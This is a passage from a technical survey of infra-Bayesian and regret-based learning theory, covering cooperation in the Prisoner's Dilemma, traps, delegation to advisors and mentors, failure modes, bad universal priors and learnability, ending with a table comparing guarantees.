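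If both players have low maximin regret, their average payoffs must be close to the value of the game, because one player's gain is the other's loss. With regret of at most 300 each over 10,000 rounds, each player's expected share of wins is between 47% and 53%.

A player with only this model will not exploit a weak opponent. Wyeth and colleagues observe that a Bayesian who has often seen an opponent choose rock might naturally respond with paper. An infra-Bayesian player can also exploit such a pattern if its prior includes narrower models, such as "the opponent chooses heads with probability at least 0.7 in every round". If that model is true, a matcher that learns it can secure an average payoff of nearly 0.7.

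### Cooperation and models of one's own reward

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most a player can guarantee against any opponent is 1 per round, by always defecting. This maximin value equals the payoff of mutual defection, so two players who defect forever have no maximin regret, although each would have earned 3 per round if both had cooperated.

When proposing agents that rely on a betting market, Kosoy suggested that an agent could do better if its list of models included incomplete ones of the form "if I follow policy π, my reward will be at least v". Such a model is a convex set, because the expected reward of a fixed policy is linear in the environment's probabilities. It does not describe the opponent. If the agent explores enough to learn the model, and v is close to what π earns, the agent will do about as well as π in the long run.

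Even a very small prior weight on a model like this can be enough to make cooperation attractive. Tit-for-tat guarantees at least T − 1 points over T rounds against any opponent, because every unanswered defection except possibly the last is followed by a round in which tit-for-tat earns 5. Always defecting guarantees T points, just one more. Now suppose the agent gives weight w to the model "if I play tit-for-tat, I will average at least 3", and the rest to the model that allows anything. Compared with always defecting, tit-for-tat gains 2T if the first model is true and loses at most 1 otherwise. Under the weighted maximin rule, it is therefore better whenever

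w > 1/(2T + 1).

Over 1,000 rounds, this is a weight of about 0.05%. If both players choose tit-for-tat for this reason, each one's model is true. Without such models, both players may defect forever, in which case the models would have been false.

The lower bound can include some slack. If the opponent defects in the last of 1,000 rounds, tit-for-tat still averages 2.997, so a model with a lower bound of 2.99 remains true. By contrast, a Bayesian whose prior contained only opponents that cooperate to the end would have no true hypothesis left.

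This calculation compares only two policies and assumes the players already have the right models. Learning the models from each other is harder, because while one player is still trying out policies, the other's tit-for-tat may average less than 3. The model is then false for that period, and a learner that discards refuted models may drop it before the first player settles on a policy. A trial defection could also end cooperation permanently if the opponent is unforgiving.

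Kosoy therefore listed several results that a full theory would need. One is a description of the classes of incomplete models that an agent can learn with regret growing more slowly than T, and a proof that an agent with a suitable prior learns them. Appel and Kosoy's later theorems provide much of this for interactions that restart every round, but not for a single endless game. Another result, which Kosoy did not prove, is that learners can satisfy enough of the models in each other's priors for play to converge.

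The approach may not lead to a Nash equilibrium even if it succeeds. Each player would do at least as well as every simple policy on its list, but a more complicated policy might still do better. Kosoy conjectured that in sufficiently simple games the players would behave as if drawing their moves at random from a Nash equilibrium.

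## Where do the guarantees fail?

In a single endless game, an agent that defects once as an experiment can end cooperation permanently. It can make such a mistake even if its hypothesis class contains the true environment. More data may not help, because the evidence that would have prevented the mistake may arrive only after the agent has made it.

### Traps

Suppose an agent chooses once between two doors and then receives rewards for T rounds. In one environment, the left door gives a reward of 1 in every round and the right door gives 0. In a second environment, the rewards are swapped. A policy that takes the left door with probability p has an expected regret of (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second. These add up to T, so every policy has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell"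 problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

Incomplete models don't remove the problem. A single environment is itself an incomplete model, a set with one member, so a class of incomplete models can contain both environments. The agent could instead use one model that contains the two environments and all their mixtures. If it then chose a door by tossing a coin, it would still lose everything half the time. It would have no maximin regret, but only because no policy can guarantee more than T/2 under that model.

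Appel and Kosoy's bounds avoid traps because every round starts afresh. If an environment resets every H steps, a wrong choice loses at most H steps of reward, and the agent can choose better in the next episode. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some bounds change the benchmark instead of requiring a real reset. In each episode, these bounds measure regret against an agent that made the same earlier choices but acts optimally from then on. An agent that has fallen into a trap has no further regret, since nothing it could do would help.

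Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general classes eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they never stop exploring. For example, suppose a learner tries an unfamiliar action with probability 1/n in round n, starting in the second round. Over a million rounds, it tries the action only about 13 times on average, but the chance that it never tries it is one in a million.

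### Deferring to an advisor

Kosoy's remedy is to give the agent an advisor. In each round, the agent either acts itself or *delegates*, letting the advisor act and observing what the advisor does. The advisor must be *sane*, meaning that it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some fixed ε. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a Markov decision process and an advisor that is sane in it.

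The agent uses Thompson sampling, drawing a new hypothesis at the start of each fixed interval. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, the action might be a trap, and the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. In the two-door example, one delegation is enough, because a sane advisor takes only the good door, which rules out the wrong hypothesis.

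Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret per step is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and that the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon grows 10,000-fold, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only tenfold. The agent can also do much better than its advisor. In a bandit problem, for example, no action is a trap, so an advisor who picks arms at random still counts as sane. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would keep earning a random player's reward.

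The other factors in the bound are large. With 10 hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the horizon has to exceed about 28 million steps before the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret, even ignoring an unspecified constant. The agent also has to know γ in advance. Most importantly, its list of hypotheses must contain the true environment and the advisor's true policy, so the guarantee against traps holds only when the problem is realizable.

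Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not require a model of the environment. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds. It never observes them. It relies instead on *local generalization*, the assumption that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

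|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where m is the mentor's policy and L is a constant.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and his co-authors prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. Their proof divides the situations between 0 and 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that is greatest in the middle. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

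The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless, such as one with finite Littlestone dimension. In the 2024 paper's algorithm, the agent learns to predict the mentor's actions. It asks for help whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering. The predictions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each. If n numbers describe a situation, the total extra chance of catastrophe shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

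The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps accumulating regret. A wrong move can cost at most T in lost reward. If the total chance of straying from the mentor's course is δ, the loss is therefore at most about δT. Plaut and colleagues prove that this total shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which gives regret of order

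T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions grows at the same rate, which is T^(3/4) for n = 1. For n = 10, average regret shrinks like T^(−1/22), and that factor takes 10²² rounds to fall to 0.1. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of similarity and must fully observe the current state.

Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one can at best match its mentor, because it learns nothing from rewards. However, it can handle infinitely many states, and its hypothesis class has to contain the mentor's policy rather than the environment. This requirement is weaker, but a human surgeon's policy may also be more complex than anything the agent can represent.

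### True models that guarantee little

A model that permits every environment is always true, but it gives the agent almost no guidance on how to act. In the game of guessing 100 copied bits, an agent whose only model permits everything can secure 50 points by tossing coins. It can secure 75 if it knows the copying rule, and 95 if it also knows that each free bit is 1 with probability at least 0.9. All three models can be true of the same sequence, but an agent whose class contains only the first has no maximin regret if it expects 50 points.

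*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines what a low-regret agent may still fail to do. One of its examples is a hot stove. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of 0.5 per day to an agent that stays away from the stove, and touching it reduces the reward by 0.2. If a run of good luck that no model explains adds 0.3 per day, an agent that touches the stove every day still receives 0.6. This is more than the guaranteed 0.5, so the agent has no maximin regret, and a regret bound allows it to keep touching the stove.

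The post also describes *failure modes*, sequences of observations that trigger bad behaviour. For example, suppose each observation is 0 or 1, the agent loses 3 points for every 1, and one of its two actions carries a penalty of another point. The agent takes the penalized action as long as the 1s appear exactly at the square-free numbers, which are those not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. About 61% of numbers are square-free, so in an environment that produces this sequence, the agent loses about 2.82 points per round, one more than necessary. But under a model that allows any sequence of observations, the worst environment shows only 1s, and the agent loses 3 points per round. The failure mode doesn't affect this worst case, so the agent has no regret.

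A partial regularity can rule out this behaviour. The square-free sequence satisfies the model "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0", under which at most two thirds of the bits can be 1s. A sensible agent therefore loses at most 2 per round. An agent with the failure mode loses 2.82 per round on the square-free sequence, so its worst-case loss under this model is at least 2.82 and its regret is at least 0.82 per round. This means that no agent with low regret against this model can have the failure mode. According to the post, low regret against a class of ordinary finite-state environments does not rule out the failure mode, because the sequence is extremely unlikely under all of them.

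Even an agent that follows the best policy for its prior can go wrong. Suppose its observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a large reward if it takes a low-reward action until a certain round. The agent may comply if its prior strongly favours models in which such promises come true over other models that would produce the same message. When the reward fails to arrive, a new message promises one later. This can continue for a fixed fraction of the agent's horizon. None of its models contains a trap, since each promise concerns a limited period, but none describes an environment that keeps sending false promises. The post acknowledges that the example needs a contrived prior.

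One proposed solution is to add models such as "the stove always burns, and everything else costs at most x on average", for many values of x. The post's objection is that such a model has to specify the period to average over. For any fixed period, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad days eventually violates the model. Averaging over the agent's whole life avoids this, but the model then depends on γ and may be impossible to test without losing too much reward. An agent would have to spend half its life touching stoves to test the claim that the stove will burn it for half its life and then turn things to gold. The same question arises in an endless game for Kosoy's models of the form "if I follow policy π, my reward will be at least v".

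In the discussion below the post, a defender of the theory replied that the agent touches the stove because it is exploring, which any learner has to do, and that early chemists might have looked just as foolish. The defender added that a natural algorithm would follow the best policy for some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if that might be beneficial. The defender also thought a prior could probably be both rich and practical to compute with, since simple deep learning algorithms work well in many domains. The critic answered that the agent in the example has already learned that the stove burns, and that the guarantee that it will stay away should still hold when the weather changes.

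The defender then tried a stronger standard. A policy is *robustly optimal* if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the model includes a little noise. Noise makes every observation possible, so the agent can no longer plan badly for events that the worst case excludes. But the defender found that a learner can't always meet this standard for every true model at once. Suppose a bad observation incurs a loss of 1 and action b incurs a loss of 0.1. Under a model that permits everything, the only robustly optimal policy is never to take b. But a narrower model may also be true, in which taking b after a good observation makes another good one more likely. Under that model, the robustly optimal policy is to take b. The defender tentatively concluded that an agent with a sufficiently rich prior may sometimes have to touch a hot stove, because it can never be certain that doing so has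 no hidden benefit.

The reply gives a good reason to expect sensible behaviour from particular algorithms, such as those that explore optimistically. But the critic is right that a regret bound doesn't require such behaviour. The bound constrains only the agent's total reward, so unexplained good luck can make up for many mistakes.

### Priors that forbid exploration

An agent can also fail by exploring too little, even if its prior gives every computable environment some weight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, shows how to make AIXI follow any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. Let ξ be a universal mixture, the kind of prior AIXI normally uses. The construction adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it deviates. The new prior is

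ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, so every computable environment keeps a positive weight. But ν and ξ make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99% certain that deviating would ruin it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most about 0.01 per step from deviating, so it keeps following π as long as it expects more than that from π. A stronger result holds for agents with a finite lifetime, where every policy is AIXI's policy under some universal prior.

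The original construction requires the class to contain the mixture itself. Leike later removed this requirement by pairing each environment with a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but punishes any deviation, and by giving the copy much more weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that AIXI still meets the weak standard of Pareto optimality under any universal prior.

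Thompson sampling makes the agent explore in spite of its prior, as it does in matching pennies. But if deviating leads to permanent ruin, an agent that explores will eventually deviate and be ruined. Choosing between an agent that explores and one that doesn't is the two-door problem again, and the agent cannot learn which choice is right from the data it collects on its original path.

### Learning over an infinite future

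To define learnability for an agent whose interaction never restarts, let V_γ(π, M) be the discounted reward that policy π guarantees under an incomplete model M:

V_γ(π, M) = min over μ in M of E[(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) | μ, π].

If each reward is between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − γ keeps this value in the same range. The regret of π against M is the highest value that any policy guarantees, minus V_γ(π, M). A class of models is *learnable* in this sense if we can choose a policy for each γ such that, for every model in the class, regret tends to zero as γ approaches 1. This definition lets the agent know its horizon in advance and allows some models to take far longer to learn than others. It is weaker than Appel and Kosoy's definition, which also requires a rate of convergence.

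*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. It also shows that if a countable class is learnable, the optimal policies for any fixed prior that gives every model positive weight will learn it. This is why the prior that forbids exploration needs traps. The class of all computable environments is not learnable because it contains the two-door problem, so giving the true environment positive weight does not guarantee learning.

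The post proves that every class of imprecise bandits is learnable. The agent plays the action with the best average reward so far and tries the others less and less often, but never stops trying them. Nature can make a bad action look good only by giving high rewards for it. If nature stops, the action's average falls and the agent switches. In the long run, the agent gets at least the reward that the best action guarantees.

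According to the post, which does not include the proof, Kosoy has also proved learnability for models with finitely many hidden states, provided they are *communicating*. A model is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that eventually takes it from one to the other with probability 1, whatever nature does within the model. A machine that can break satisfies this condition if the agent can always repair it, but not if a breakdown is permanent.

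The condition rules out traps in the models, but the environment may still contain them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the model that permits any opponent has only one state, so an agent can learn it even if a trial defection permanently ends cooperation.

Brittany Gelb's 2025 sequence, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, gives a more systematic account. For robust Markov decision processes with discounting and an infinite future, it covers the existence of an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. It also explains how an agent can merge the states of an ordinary Markov decision process into a smaller robust one and still have guarantees in the original. For example, if wear raises a machine's chance of breaking from 0.1 to 0.5 per step, an agent that ignores wear can treat "working" as one state with a chance of breaking anywhere in that range. This model is correct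 however the machine wears out, but the agent can't use it to plan to run a new machine fast and an old one slowly.

The sequence also covers repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, where pseudocausality is again the condition that connects the best policy under the model with the best policy in the original problem. A proof that an optimal policy exists does not show how quickly an agent can learn it, and the learnability results above guarantee success only in the limit.

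### The guarantees compared

The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors. "Limit only" means that the theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes.

| Method or result | Main assumption | Benchmark | Rate | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | None about the environment | Log loss of any hypothesis in the class | Excess of at most ln(1/w) | All hypotheses are bad |
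| Linear bandit with a slightly wrong model | Rewards within ε of a linear model | Best action | √(dn) + εn√d | Tasks much longer than 1/ε² rounds |
| Kosoy's 2017 forecaster | A true incomplete model on the list | Forecasts consistent with that model | Limit only | Acting on forecasts that are consistent but too optimistic |
| Predictor with a reflective oracle | Computable limits on the next bit's probability | Forecasts within those limits | At most (K + C)/ε² errors larger than ε | No program can compute the predictor |
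| IUCB | A true model made of linear equations | Maximin value | √N | Models made of inequalities |
| E2D | A true model, and rounds that start afresh | Maximin value | √T if the coefficient is proportional to ε | Traps without resets, uninformative models |
| Exp3 | Bounded losses | Best fixed action in hindsight | √T | Environments that react to actions |
| Exp3 in blocks | An environment with a short memory | Best fixed action, counting reactions | T^(2/3) | Long or permanent memory |
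| Value tables for games with hidden opponent moves | Episodes that reset | Value against an opponent limited to the policies it used | √T | Far too much computation |
| Agnostic policy learning | The same rules in every episode | Best policy in a class | min(Aᴴ, number of policies, SA)/ε² episodes | Long horizons with many states and policies |
| Optimistic Q-learning with a small memory | A finite averaging time | Best policy of any kind | T^(4/5) + 4ΔT | Merging histories that require different actions, permanent mistakes |
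| Value-based learning with a predictor | The policy converges | Ratifiable policies | Limit only | Policies that never settle, ratifiable policies with low reward |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Slightly more computation than the hypotheses | Promises that survive testing | Limit only | Actions that affect later rewards |
| Kalai and Lehrer's theorem | A grain of truth and known payoffs | Play close to a Nash equilibrium | Limit only | Best replies outside the class |
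| Thompson sampling with a reflective oracle | All players share one oracle | Best reply from the current history | Limit only | No shared oracle, and past mistakes don't count |
| Discounted learning of incomplete models | Imprecise bandits or communicating models, one of them true | Maximin value | Limit only, as γ approaches 1 | Models with traps, uninformative models |
| Delegating to an advisor | The truth on a finite list, and a sane advisor | Best policy | (1 − γ)^(1/4) per step | A missing true hypothesis, an unsafe advisor |
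| Asking a mentor | A learnable mentor policy and local generalization | The mentor's reward | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Situations with many dimensions, misjudged similarity |
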